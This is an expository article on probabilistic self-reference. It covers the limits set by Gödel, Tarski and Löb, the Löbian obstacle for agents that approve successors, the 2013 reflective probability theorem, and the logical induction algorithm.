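# Probabilistic self-reference and the limits set by Gödel, Tarski and Löb

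## What a formal system cannot say or prove about itself

Probabilistic self-reference is the study of reasoners that assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities. It starts from theorems that Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Martin Löb published between 1931 and 1955. The theorems concern formal systems, which either prove a sentence or don't. A consistent formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language, prove its own consistency, or prove in general that whatever it proves is true. From about 2013, researchers in agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents) asked whether a reasoner that uses probabilities would face weaker limits. Much of this work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The limits mattered to these researchers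 because an agent that plans ahead, or builds another agent, has to reason about conclusions nobody has reached yet.

### Peano arithmetic and the diagonal lemma

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, simple enough that a program can check whether a given text is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). It has a handful of axioms for zero, "add one", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction, that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction is infinitely many axioms, one for each property that a formula can express, but a program can still recognise them.

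PA's sentences are about numbers, so Gödel gave every formula and proof a code number to let PA express claims about sentences. The code number of a sentence φ is written 'φ'. Whether x codes a proof of the sentence with code y is a question of arithmetic, and PA can express it with a formula, Prf(x, y). The formula Prov(y), short for "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)", expresses provability. If φ has a proof in PA, PA also proves Prov('φ'), because checking a proof is a finite calculation, but if φ has no proof, PA may be unable to prove that it has none.

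The diagonal lemma supplies the self-reference. For any formula A(x) there is a sentence D such that PA proves

D ↔ A('D').

To construct D, let s(n) be the code of the sentence produced by replacing the variable in formula number n with the numeral for n. A program can compute s, so PA can express it. Take the formula A(s(x)), call its code number b, and let D be A(s(b)). By definition, s(b) is the code of the sentence produced by replacing the variable in formula number b with the numeral for b. That sentence is D, so D is equivalent to A('D').

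The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* credits the general lemma to Rudolf Carnap in 1934; Gödel had proved only the case he needed. It also warns against the common description of D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has property A. The lemma shows that D is provably equivalent to the statement that D has property A, but not that the two have the same meaning. The theorems below require only the equivalence.

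### Truth

Tarski's question was whether a language can have a formula True(x) such that, for every sentence φ of that language,

True('φ') ↔ φ.

The formula True(x) must satisfy True('φ') ↔ φ for every sentence φ of the system. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" should count as true exactly if 2 + 2 is 4. But applying the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x) gives the liar sentence L, with L ↔ ¬True('L'). Since True('L') ↔ L must also hold, it follows that True('L') ↔ ¬True('L'), a contradiction. So no consistent system with enough arithmetic has such a formula. Gödel discovered this first, in 1930, while trying to prove the consistency of a stronger theory from arithmetic.

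Tarski's own response was a hierarchy of languages that starts with arithmetic. Each richer language can define truth for the one below it, but no language in the hierarchy has a truth predicate for itself. The other well-known response uses Stephen Kleene's logic with a third truth value, in which the liar sentence is neither true nor false. In 1975 Saul Kripke used this logic to build a language that contains a partial truth predicate of its own. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, an excerpt from 2013 work by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, notes that this language has no predicate for "undefined" and that nothing bounds how many sentences end up undefined. This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in self-reference, since many properties worth reasoning about end up undefined along with the paradoxes.

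### Proof

Unlike truth, provability in PA can be defined by a formula of PA, so applying the same construction to it produces an undecided sentence instead of Tarski's contradiction. The construction gives a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬Prov('G'). If PA proved G, it would also prove Prov('G'), and therefore ¬G. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. Under a slightly stronger assumption, it does not prove ¬G either. J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for that assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence. More generally, any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute, which is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Adding G as an axiom produces a new system with a new undecided sentence.

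The second theorem follows because PA can carry out this argument itself. Let Con(PA) be the sentence ¬Prov('0 = 1'). PA proves Con(PA) → G, so if it also proved Con(PA), it would prove G. A consistent PA cannot prove G, so it cannot prove its own consistency either. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA's consistency in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond PA.

Löb's theorem concerns the claim "if PA proves φ, then φ", which sounds even safer than the claim that PA is consistent. PA proves this claim, written Prov('φ') → φ, only when it already proves φ. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) treats this as a limit on "self-trust". For example, φ might be a false conjecture that nobody has yet refuted. If PA proved Prov('φ') → φ for this conjecture, it would also prove the conjecture itself.

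The derivation is worth following, because later attempts to escape have to break it somewhere. Suppose PA proves Prov('φ') → φ.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ (Prov('ψ') → φ).
2. Imagine a proof of ψ. With step 1 it yields a proof of Prov('ψ') → φ. Checking it yields a proof of Prov('ψ'). Together these give a proof of φ. PA can follow this reasoning, so PA proves Prov('ψ') → Prov('φ').
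3. Combine that with the starting assumption: PA proves Prov('ψ') → φ.
4. But this is the right-hand side of step 1, so PA proves ψ.
5. Hence PA proves Prov('ψ'), and by step 3 it proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if φ is provable, then φ" for every sentence φ proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. Proving the implication for even one φ that the theory refutes makes the theory inconsistent. When φ is 0 = 1, the implication is equivalent to the theory's consistency statement, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's.

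The same five steps apply to knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) reads Prov as "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" and examines the logics that philosophers and game theorists commonly use. The standard logic of knowledge has "what the agent knows is true" as an axiom. Once the language contains sentences like ψ, the agent knows everything. The standard logic of belief has a much weaker axiom, that the agent never believes a contradiction, but it too becomes inconsistent. A defender can reply that these logics leave such sentences out. Ahrenbach objects that they already include self-referential notions such as common knowledge, but this is not a strong answer, because the self-reference in common knowledge does not generate ψ. The defence still fails for an agent that reasons about arithmetic, because the diagonal lemma guarantees that ψ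 exists.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked out the consequence for agents in 2013. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a simple example. A machine M may perform some action once it has established a sentence A. To save time, M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same system M uses. The assistant reports that it has proved A. M now has Prov('A') but cannot infer A from it. M has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already has a guarantee that the check will succeed.

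Weaver shows that changing M's licence so that Prov('A') permits whatever A permits solves only part of the problem. M might prove "A or Prov('A')" without being able to prove either half. Or the condition for acting might have the form "for all n, A(n)", and M might prove that every instance is provable without being able to prove the general statement. No consistent system can make this second inference in every case. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The system can show that every instance is provable, because either n codes no such proof, and a calculation confirms it, or n does code one, and then the system is inconsistent and proves everything. If the system could then infer "for all n, A(n)", it would have proved its own consistency.

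The problem is harder when the second machine acts for itself. Suppose a parent agent reasons in a theory T and will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe. The parent cannot list those actions in advance, since successors are often built to find actions that the parent could not. It knows only that the successor will act only on a proof, in its own theory T′, that the action is safe. So the parent must prove "if T′ proves that action a is safe, then a is safe" for every action a that might come up. If T′ is the same theory as T, then by Löb's theorem the parent can prove this only for actions that T already proves safe.

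The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let PA₁ be PA plus every sentence of the form "if PA proves φ, then φ", and let PA₂ be PA₁ plus the same for PA₁. An agent using PA₂ can approve a successor that uses PA₁, which can approve one that uses PA, where this sequence ends. Starting with a stronger theory allows more generations, but each must still use a weaker theory than its parent. This is the Löbian obstacle, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes it in the same terms, as a sequence of agents with successively weaker logical theories. The book also makes the fair objection that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning, after the field had moved away from systems based on logic. The obstacle applies to an idealised agent that insists on proof, and it is some evidence that proof was the wrong standard for such an agent.

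Weaver's own proposal keeps certainty but gives up part of classical logic. It adds a predicate for "assertible", with the rule that A implies "A is assertible" but not the converse, and drops the law of excluded middle for sentences containing the predicate. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. M may then act on assertibility, but still has no general way to infer A from "A is assertible".

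### Nonstandard models and coherent probabilities

Incompleteness provides different models over which probabilities can be spread. A model of PA is a structure in which all its axioms hold, and the ordinary natural numbers are the standard model. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so PA together with ¬Con(PA) is also consistent and has a model. That model contains an element x that satisfies Prf(x, '0 = 1'). No ordinary number does, and PA proves so for each one individually, so x must lie beyond all of them. It is an "infinite" number in a structure that still satisfies PA's axioms. Models with such extra elements are called nonstandard, and no list of axioms that a program can recognise excludes them. The probability predicate of the 2013 theorem depends on them.

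A sentence that PA leaves open is true in some models and false in others, and a reasoner can divide its confidence between them. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call an assignment P of probabilities to sentences coherent, relative to a theory T, if it meets two conditions:

- if T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1;
- if T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

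The familiar rules of probability follow, such as P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent P corresponds to a weighting of the complete consistent extensions of T, which are all the ways to settle every sentence T leaves undecided without contradiction. P(φ) is the total weight of the extensions that contain φ. A coherent P might give Con(PA) probability 0.9 and put the remaining 0.1 on extensions that only nonstandard models satisfy.

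Coherence is a strong requirement. PA proves every true statement of the form "this program halts with output 7", so a coherent P assigns probability 1 to the correct output of every program that halts, however long it runs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the state of someone who has thought forever. No program can compute a coherent P. If one could, we could use it to separate the sentences PA proves from those it refutes, by answering "yes" when the probability is near 1 and "no" when it is near 0. A relative of Gödel's first theorem shows that no program can do this.

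MIRI's draft proposes that although a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, it may be able to contain a symbol for its own probability function. The draft replaces the equivalence True('φ') ↔ φ with a requirement that the system hold correct beliefs about the probabilities it assigns. Requiring exactly correct beliefs would bring back the liar paradox, through a sentence equivalent to "my probability is below 1", so the draft requires them to be correct only to within an arbitrarily small margin.

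One could likewise replace "provable" with "probable". Step 2 of Löb's derivation combines two proofs into a third with no loss of certainty, but a conclusion drawn from two premises with probability 0.9 each may have a probability of only 0.8. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) studies estimates that rest on heuristic arguments and remain open to revision. It finds it plausible that such an estimator could trust itself, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors.

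## A probability predicate that describes itself: the 2013 theorem

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász proved that a language can contain a symbol for a reasoner's own probabilities if the reasoner only has to be right about them to within an arbitrarily small margin.

The construction starts from a language L and a consistent theory T in L, for example PA. T must be strong enough for the diagonal lemma and must have names for the rational numbers. Adding a new symbol P to L gives a larger language L′. A coherent distribution over L′ assigns a probability to every sentence of L′, including those containing P. P(φ), without quotation marks, is the probability that the distribution assigns to φ, while P('φ') is an expression inside L′, and sentences containing it have probabilities of their own. Coherence does not require the two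 to agree. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* gives the example of a coherent distribution that assigns φ probability 1 and the sentence "P('φ') = 1" probability 0.

The theorem is that some coherent distribution over L′ assigns probability 1 to T and also satisfies, for every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

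Under the outer reflection principle, a distribution that assigns φ a probability of 0.7234 must be certain (that is, assign probability 1) that P('φ') lies between 0.72 and 0.73, between 0.723 and 0.724, and so on for every such interval around the actual value. If P(φ) is below a, the distribution is certain that P('φ') is below a, so it assigns probability 0 to the sentence "a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b". The same holds if P(φ) is above b.

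### Why exact self-knowledge fails

A stronger principle would make the implication run both ways, so that the distribution assigns probability 1 to the statement that a sentence's probability lies in a given interval exactly when that statement is true. No coherent distribution satisfies this. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G with G ↔ P('G') < 1. Under the two-way principle, P(G) < 1 holds exactly when the distribution assigns probability 1 to "P('G') < 1". But that statement is equivalent to G, so P(G) < 1 would hold exactly when P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.

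Principles that include the endpoints of a range also fail. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, proves this for a rule of introspection. Under this rule, if a sentence's probability is at least r, the reasoner is certain that it is, and otherwise the reasoner is certain that it is not. Let π be equivalent to "P('π') is not at least 1/2". If P(π) is 1/2 or more, the reasoner is certain of this, so π has probability 0, which is a contradiction. If P(π) is below 1/2, the reasoner is certain of that, so π has probability 1, which is also a contradiction.

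Because open intervals exclude their endpoints, P(π) can be exactly 1/2. The outer reflection principle then requires certainty that P('π') lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001. It doesn't restrict the probability that the value is above 1/2 or the probability that it is below, because no open interval that ends at 1/2 contains 1/2.

The value 1 requires the same care. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that adding "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1" to a minimal set of axioms for a probability predicate that applies to itself makes them inconsistent. The outer reflection principle is slightly weaker. When P(φ) = 1, the distribution must assign probability 1 to P('φ') being above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on, but not necessarily to P('φ') being equal to 1.

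### The proof

The proof treats a distribution as a point in a space with one coordinate for each sentence of L′, each coordinate running from 0 to 1. Let A be the set of coherent distributions that assign probability 1 to T. Three facts about A matter:

- A is not empty. T is consistent, so it has a model, and a distribution can put all its weight on that model.
- A is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in A is also in A.
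- A is compact. The whole space is compact by a standard result (Tychonoff's theorem), and A is a closed part of it, because the conditions for coherence are equations that survive when every coordinate converges to a limit.

For any distribution P in A, P's reflection statements are the sentences "a < P('φ') < b" for which P(φ) lies between a and b. Let f(P) be the set of all distributions in A that assign probability 1 to every one of these statements. If P belongs to f(P), it assigns probability 1 to all its own reflection statements, as the theorem requires.

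The set f(P) is never empty. T has no axioms about the new symbol, so some model of T gives each P('φ') a value inside all the listed intervals, and the distribution Q that puts all its weight on this model belongs to f(P). Q is right about P but usually not about itself, since it assigns every sentence either 0 or 1. The set f(P) is also convex, because an average of two distributions that are certain of everything on the list is certain of it too.

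The remaining condition is that f has a closed graph, which means that if distributions P₁, P₂, … converge to P, Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ), then Q belongs to f(P). To check this, take any reflection statement of P, say "a < P('φ') < b". Since P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) once n is large enough. Every such Qₙ therefore assigns the statement probability 1, and so does the limit Q. This step needs open intervals. If P(φ) could equal an endpoint, the values Pₙ(φ) might approach it from outside the interval, and then no Qₙ would have to assign the statement probability 1.

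Kakutani's fixed-point theorem states that if a map sends each point of a nonempty, compact, convex set to a nonempty convex subset of that set, and has a closed graph, then some point belongs to its own image. So some P belongs to f(P). The argument proves that such a distribution exists but gives no way to find one.

As stated, the theorem does not allow T's axioms to use the new symbol P, so PA's induction would not cover properties that mention P. This is easy to fix by adding the missing induction axioms, because the argument needs only that the enlarged T is consistent with the reflection statements of every coherent distribution that might come up. PA with the added axioms meets this condition because induction holds for any property of the standard natural numbers, including one that mentions P.

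### The sentence "my probability is below 30%"

The diagonal lemma provides a sentence W for which

W ↔ P('W') < 0.3.

The sentence W is equivalent to the statement that P('W') is below 0.3. If P(W) were below 0.3, the distribution would assign probability 1 to that statement, and so to W. If P(W) were above 0.3, the distribution would assign probability 1 to the statement that P('W') is above 0.3, and so probability 0 to W. Both cases are contradictory, so P(W) is exactly 0.3.

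The distribution assigns probability 1 to P('W') lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001. It assigns probability 0.3 to P('W') being below 0.3, because that statement is W itself, and probability 0.7 to P('W') being 0.3 or more. If it assigned probability 1 to P('W') being exactly 0.3, W would have probability 0, which would bring back the contradiction.

Cases like W can arise without any logical trick. In an example Campbell-Moore adapts from Hilary Greaves, Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is too poor an actor to hide what she thinks. So she will get the promotion exactly if her confidence that she will get it is below 1/2. Egan and Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in such a position should not believe that this connection holds. That is at least arguable for Alice, but it does not help with W, because arithmetic proves the corresponding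 equivalence. Banning self-reference would also limit what the language can express. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, points out that the usual restricted languages cannot easily express "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", which refers to all of Billy's beliefs at once.

A variant of W shows how much uncertainty the principle forces on a reasoner. Take any sentence H with positive probability h, and a rational number p between h/3 and 2h/3. Let K be equivalent to "H, and P('K') < p". The argument used for W shows that P(K) = p, so K splits H into two parts, each with at most two thirds of H's probability. Repeating the split makes the probabilities of the parts arbitrarily small, so no complete assignment of truth values to the sentences of L′ can have positive probability, however much the reasoner learns about the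 rest of mathematics.

### Two early objections

MIRI announced the result in 2013 as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. An early reader of the draft objected that the main theorem was trivial and seemed to tacitly introduce a metalanguage, a separate language for talking about the original one.

The charge of triviality was correct about the theorem as printed, because a misprint of L for L′ limited the reflection principle to sentences of L, which do not contain the new symbol. To satisfy that version, one can pick a model of T, assign each sentence of L the value 1 if it is true in the model and 0 if it is false, and let P('φ') record the result. The proof, however, already covered the larger language L′. This solution fails for L′ because a sentence equivalent to "my probability is below 0.5" cannot have probability 0 or 1.

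The complaint about the metalanguage partly stands. The outer reflection principle compares P('φ') with the actual value P(φ), which has to be described from outside the system. The theorem does not provide a formula of the original language that defines this value. The distribution assigns probability 1 to each individual reflection statement, but the *Walkthrough* notes that a contradiction follows if it also assigns probability 1 to the general claim that it satisfies the principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the distribution also cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence combined with an inner reflection principle. The theorem does improve on Tarski's hierarchy in one respect, because a single symbol applies to every sentence of its own language.

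Other readers disliked the one-way implication, and the sentence G with G ↔ P('G') < 1 shows why. If P(G) were below 1, the distribution would assign probability 1 to P('G') < 1 and therefore to G, a contradiction. So P(G) must be 1. But then the distribution also assigns probability 1 to P('G') < 1, which is false. Christiano was willing to accept such errors, since programmers already avoid relying on exact comparisons between decimal numbers. That seems reasonable when the error is smaller than any positive fraction, but it is odd for an ideal reasoner to be certain of a falsehood about itself.

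The paper concludes that Tarski's result depends, in a way, on the "infinite precision" that comes with complete certainty. This fairly describes what happens to the liar paradox. But P is a predicate for confidence, which can differ from truth. If the distribution assigns Con(PA) a probability of 0.9, then P('Con(PA)') is about 0.9 whether or not PA is consistent.

### The cost in nonstandard models

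The margin of error appears as an infinitesimal in some of the models over which the distribution spreads its weight. The distribution assigns probability 1 to P('W') > 0.3 − 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n. There are countably many of these statements, so they all hold together in models with a total weight of 1. W holds in models with a total weight of 0.3, and in those models P('W') is below 0.3. So P('W') falls short of 0.3 by a positive amount smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n. No positive real number is that small, so these models contain infinitesimals and are therefore nonstandard.

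Because P(G) is 1, the distribution assigns probability 1 to P('G') being below 1, and also to its being above 1 − 1/n for each ordinary positive integer n. Models in which P('G') is below 1 by an infinitesimal gap therefore carry all of the weight. If T also proves that for every positive number there is a natural number n with 1/n smaller than it, then the infinitesimal gap requires an infinite n. In that case the natural numbers in these models are nonstandard too, and models with the standard natural numbers have weight zero.

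Let A(n) be "n is positive and P('G') < 1 − 1/n". It follows that the distribution assigns probability 0 to A(n) for each ordinary n, but probability 1 to "some n satisfies A(n)". Campbell-Moore observes that the 2013 construction therefore badly fails the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, …, n has it. The distribution still gets every calculation in PA right, but its assignments to general statements about its own probabilities may depend on nonstandard numbers.

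Insisting on the Gaifman condition has its own drawback. Gaifman and Snir (1982) required it in a framework that interprets arithmetic only in the standard model, and their distributions assign probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that no formula of arithmetic can define such a distribution. If one could, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, contradicting Tarski's theorem.

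### The cost in computability

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a system of inductive logic to serve as a design for a learning machine. Mercier and colleagues take two requirements from Putnam's work, that the language be rich enough for science and that the probabilities be accessible, ideally computable. These requirements conflict once the language contains arithmetic, even for a distribution that does not describe itself, because no program can compute a coherent distribution that assigns probability 1 to the axioms of PA.

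The connection with incompleteness is direct. If a program could compute such a distribution to any desired accuracy, we could use it to build a complete theory:

1. List all the sentences of the language and start with an empty theory, which has probability 1.
2. Take the next sentence φ. The current theory has positive probability, and this is the sum of the probability that it holds together with φ and the probability that it holds together with ¬φ. At least one of these is positive.
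3. Compute both to greater and greater accuracy until one of them turns out to be above zero. Add φ or ¬φ accordingly, and go back to step 2.

The search in step 3 always ends because at least one of the two numbers is positive. The resulting theory settles every sentence. It is consistent because each finite part of it has positive probability and a contradiction has probability 0. It contains PA because the negation of each PA axiom has probability 0, so the procedure never adds it. So a program could list a complete and consistent extension of PA, which is impossible by Gödel's first theorem in Rosser's form.

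Incompleteness thus reappears as uncomputability. Mercier and colleagues find that dropping the fixed standard model and defining probability in terms of provability allows distributions that arithmetic can define, but these are still not computable. A real reasoner could therefore at best approach the ideal that the 2013 theorem describes. Garrabrant and colleagues note that some algorithms converge to a coherent distribution in the limit, but that this guarantees little about their output at any finite time.

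### Other designs

Campbell-Moore keeps the standard natural numbers but gives up precise probabilities for some sentences. She extends Kripke's method for truth to a set of possible worlds, each with a measure of how likely the reasoner in it considers the others. Evaluation proceeds in stages, starting with sentences that mention neither truth nor probability. "φ has probability at least 0.3" becomes true once φ is true in worlds with a total measure of at least 0.3, and false once φ is false in worlds with a total measure above 0.7. If φ is true in worlds with a third of the measure, false in worlds with another third and undecided in the rest, its probability is the range from 1/3 to 2/3. Later stages never reverse earlier results, so the evaluation eventually stops changing. If it starts with no sentence assigned a value, a sentence like W never gets one, and its probability remains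 the whole range from 0 to 1, whereas the 2013 theorem gives exactly 0.3. A version of the Gaifman condition holds if the underlying measures are suitable, but "the liar sentence is true or it is not" no longer has probability 1.

The revision theory of truth keeps classical logic and lets truth values change from one stage to the next. It starts from a guess about which sentences are true and repeatedly applies Tarski's equivalence, True('φ') ↔ φ, to get the next guess. Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2019), in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, describe how "0 = 0 is true" becomes stable while the liar keeps switching between true and false. Campbell-Moore's thesis extends Hannes Leitgeb's idea of using the share of stages at which a sentence is true as its probability. The liar then gets a probability of about 1/2. W is true whenever its share so far is below 0.3 and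 false otherwise, so its share approaches 0.3. However, the sequence continues beyond infinitely many stages, and there is no good reason to treat any single stage as the correct one.

Reflective oracles apply the idea to programs. A program may toss coins and may ask an oracle whether some program, possibly itself, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer correctly when the probability is strictly above or below p, but may answer at random when it is exactly p. Consider a program that asks whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes half the time, and the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that such oracles exist using the infinite-dimensional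 version of Kakutani's theorem.

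## Logical induction: a computable reasoner with beliefs about its own beliefs

No program can compute a coherent distribution over the sentences of PA, but a program can output new probabilities every day and correct them as proofs arrive. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes such a program. Its probabilities become coherent in the limit, and its beliefs about its own probabilities become accurate long before that.

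The program deals with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one accepts. For example, only calculation can settle whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and someone who has not done the calculation would sensibly give it a probability of 10%. A coherent distribution cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assigns probability 1 to the correct result of every calculation from the start.

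### Prices, traders and the criterion

In this setting, a slow theorem prover has listed a finite set of theorems by day n, for example every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price of φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ that day.

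A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula that gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on prices up to and including that day's. It may use only addition, multiplication, maximums and division by numbers no smaller than 1, so the orders vary continuously with the prices. A trader runs in polynomial time if the time it needs to write its day-n strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

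Some shares never pay out, because PA leaves some sentences undecided. The definition therefore uses the value of a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

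Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks a limited sum until the theorem prover lists the sentence, and then gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never decides. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and the market prices φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total, and once the prover has listed "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

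Under the logical induction criterion, a market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. The criterion weakens an older requirement, argued for by Bruno de Finetti and others, that a rational person's probabilities should never allow a bookmaker to guarantee a profit. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that a bookmaker can do this just by knowing a logical fact that the person doesn't, so only someone who knew all of logic could meet the requirement. The logical induction criterion lets the reasoner lose some bets to better-informed traders, as long as no efficient trader can keep winning without limit. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, presents the criterion as one answer to the problem of assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

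### Pricing "my price today is below 80 cents"

Traders respond to prices, and the reasoner has to choose prices that those responses cannot exploit. A self-referential sentence shows the difficulty. The prices come from a program, so PA can already express them without a new symbol. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence χ for which PA proves

χ ↔ Pₙ('χ') < 0.8.

Suppose a trader buys one share of χ if the price is below 79 cents and sells one if it is above 81. Between those prices its order changes linearly with the price, so it buys half a share at 79.5 cents and sells half at 80.5. At 80 cents it doesn't trade, so the reasoner can publish that price without losing anything.

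Now suppose the trader buys a full share at any price below 80 cents and sells a full share at any price of 80 cents or more. If the price is below 80 cents, χ is true, and the trader has paid less than 80 cents for something worth $1. If the price is 80 cents or more, χ is false, and the trader has received at least 80 cents for something worthless. The reasoner therefore loses at least 20 cents at every possible price, and a trader that repeated this daily with each new day's version of χ would exploit any market. If the definition allowed such traders, no logical inductor could exist.

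Continuity limits how precisely a trader can react to a price. It serves the same purpose as the open intervals in the 2013 theorem, but it restricts the traders rather than what the reasoner must believe.

### The algorithm

The algorithm has three parts. MarketMaker sets prices against a single trader, TradingFirm combines all polynomial-time traders into one, and Budgeter limits how much each trader can lose.

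MarketMaker receives the trader's strategy for the day, which mentions only finitely many sentences. One way to adjust each sentence's price is to add the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtract the number it would sell, stopping at 0 and 1. This rule is continuous because the strategy is. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself has a fixed point, so some set of prices stays the same under the rule. At those prices the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, and none of these can make a profit. In the 80-cent example, the only such price is 80 cents.

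Brouwer's theorem does not locate the fixed point, and its coordinates may not be rational. MarketMaker therefore goes through a list of all rational prices until it finds some at which the day's trade would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. On day 10 this allowance is about a tenth of a cent, so against the continuous trader above, MarketMaker could choose any price between roughly 79.995 and 80.001 cents. The allowances for all days add up to $1, so the trader can never gain more than that in total.

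The remaining step is to find one trader that can stand in for all the others. A program can list every polynomial-time trader by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit and recording "no trade" whenever the program exceeds its limit. Budgeter then scales down each trader's orders so that the trader never loses more than a budget of b dollars in any plausible world. Without this cap, adding the traders' orders together would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's winnings. Budgeter leaves a trader unchanged if that trader would never have lost b dollars.

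TradingFirm includes trader number k from day k onwards, once for each whole-number budget b, with its orders multiplied by 2^(−k−b). These weights keep the combined losses to at most $2. If any polynomial-time trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies would too. TradingFirm would then exploit the market as well, because its fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains would outweigh its bounded losses on the others. But MarketMaker sets prices that limit TradingFirm's gains to at most $1, so no polynomial-time trader can exploit them.

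The 2013 proof needed a fixed point for infinitely many sentences at once and gave no way to find it. MarketMaker succeeds because it handles only finitely many sentences each day and needs only an approximate fixed point. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses a similar circularity in a related construction, the "reflective universal inductor". This predictor consults an oracle, and the oracle's answers must match what the predictor computes with the oracle's help. The paper's proof finds a fixed point in a space that contains oracles and predictors together.

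### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derive each of the inductor's properties by describing a trader that would exploit any market without it. For example, every sentence's price must converge, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices form a coherent distribution.

The inductor also learns to assign high probability to theorems before they are proved. If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, even if the proofs are extremely long. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying these theorems at a discount and profit once they were proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

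Sometimes there is no pattern to learn. Suppose the nth sentence states that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody could calculate the digit by day n. If no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 10 cents. The total price of the ten sentences giving the digit's possible values also tends to $1. Once the theorem prover reaches the digit, the price of each sentence moves to $0 or $1.

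### Introspection and paradox

The introspection theorem concerns the inductor's beliefs about its own current prices. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be sentences that a program can write down efficiently, and let aₙ and bₙ be efficiently computable bounds. Choose efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to zero. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the inductor assigns a probability above 1 − εₙ to "aₙ < Pₙ('φₙ') < bₙ";
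- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, it assigns that statement a probability below εₙ.

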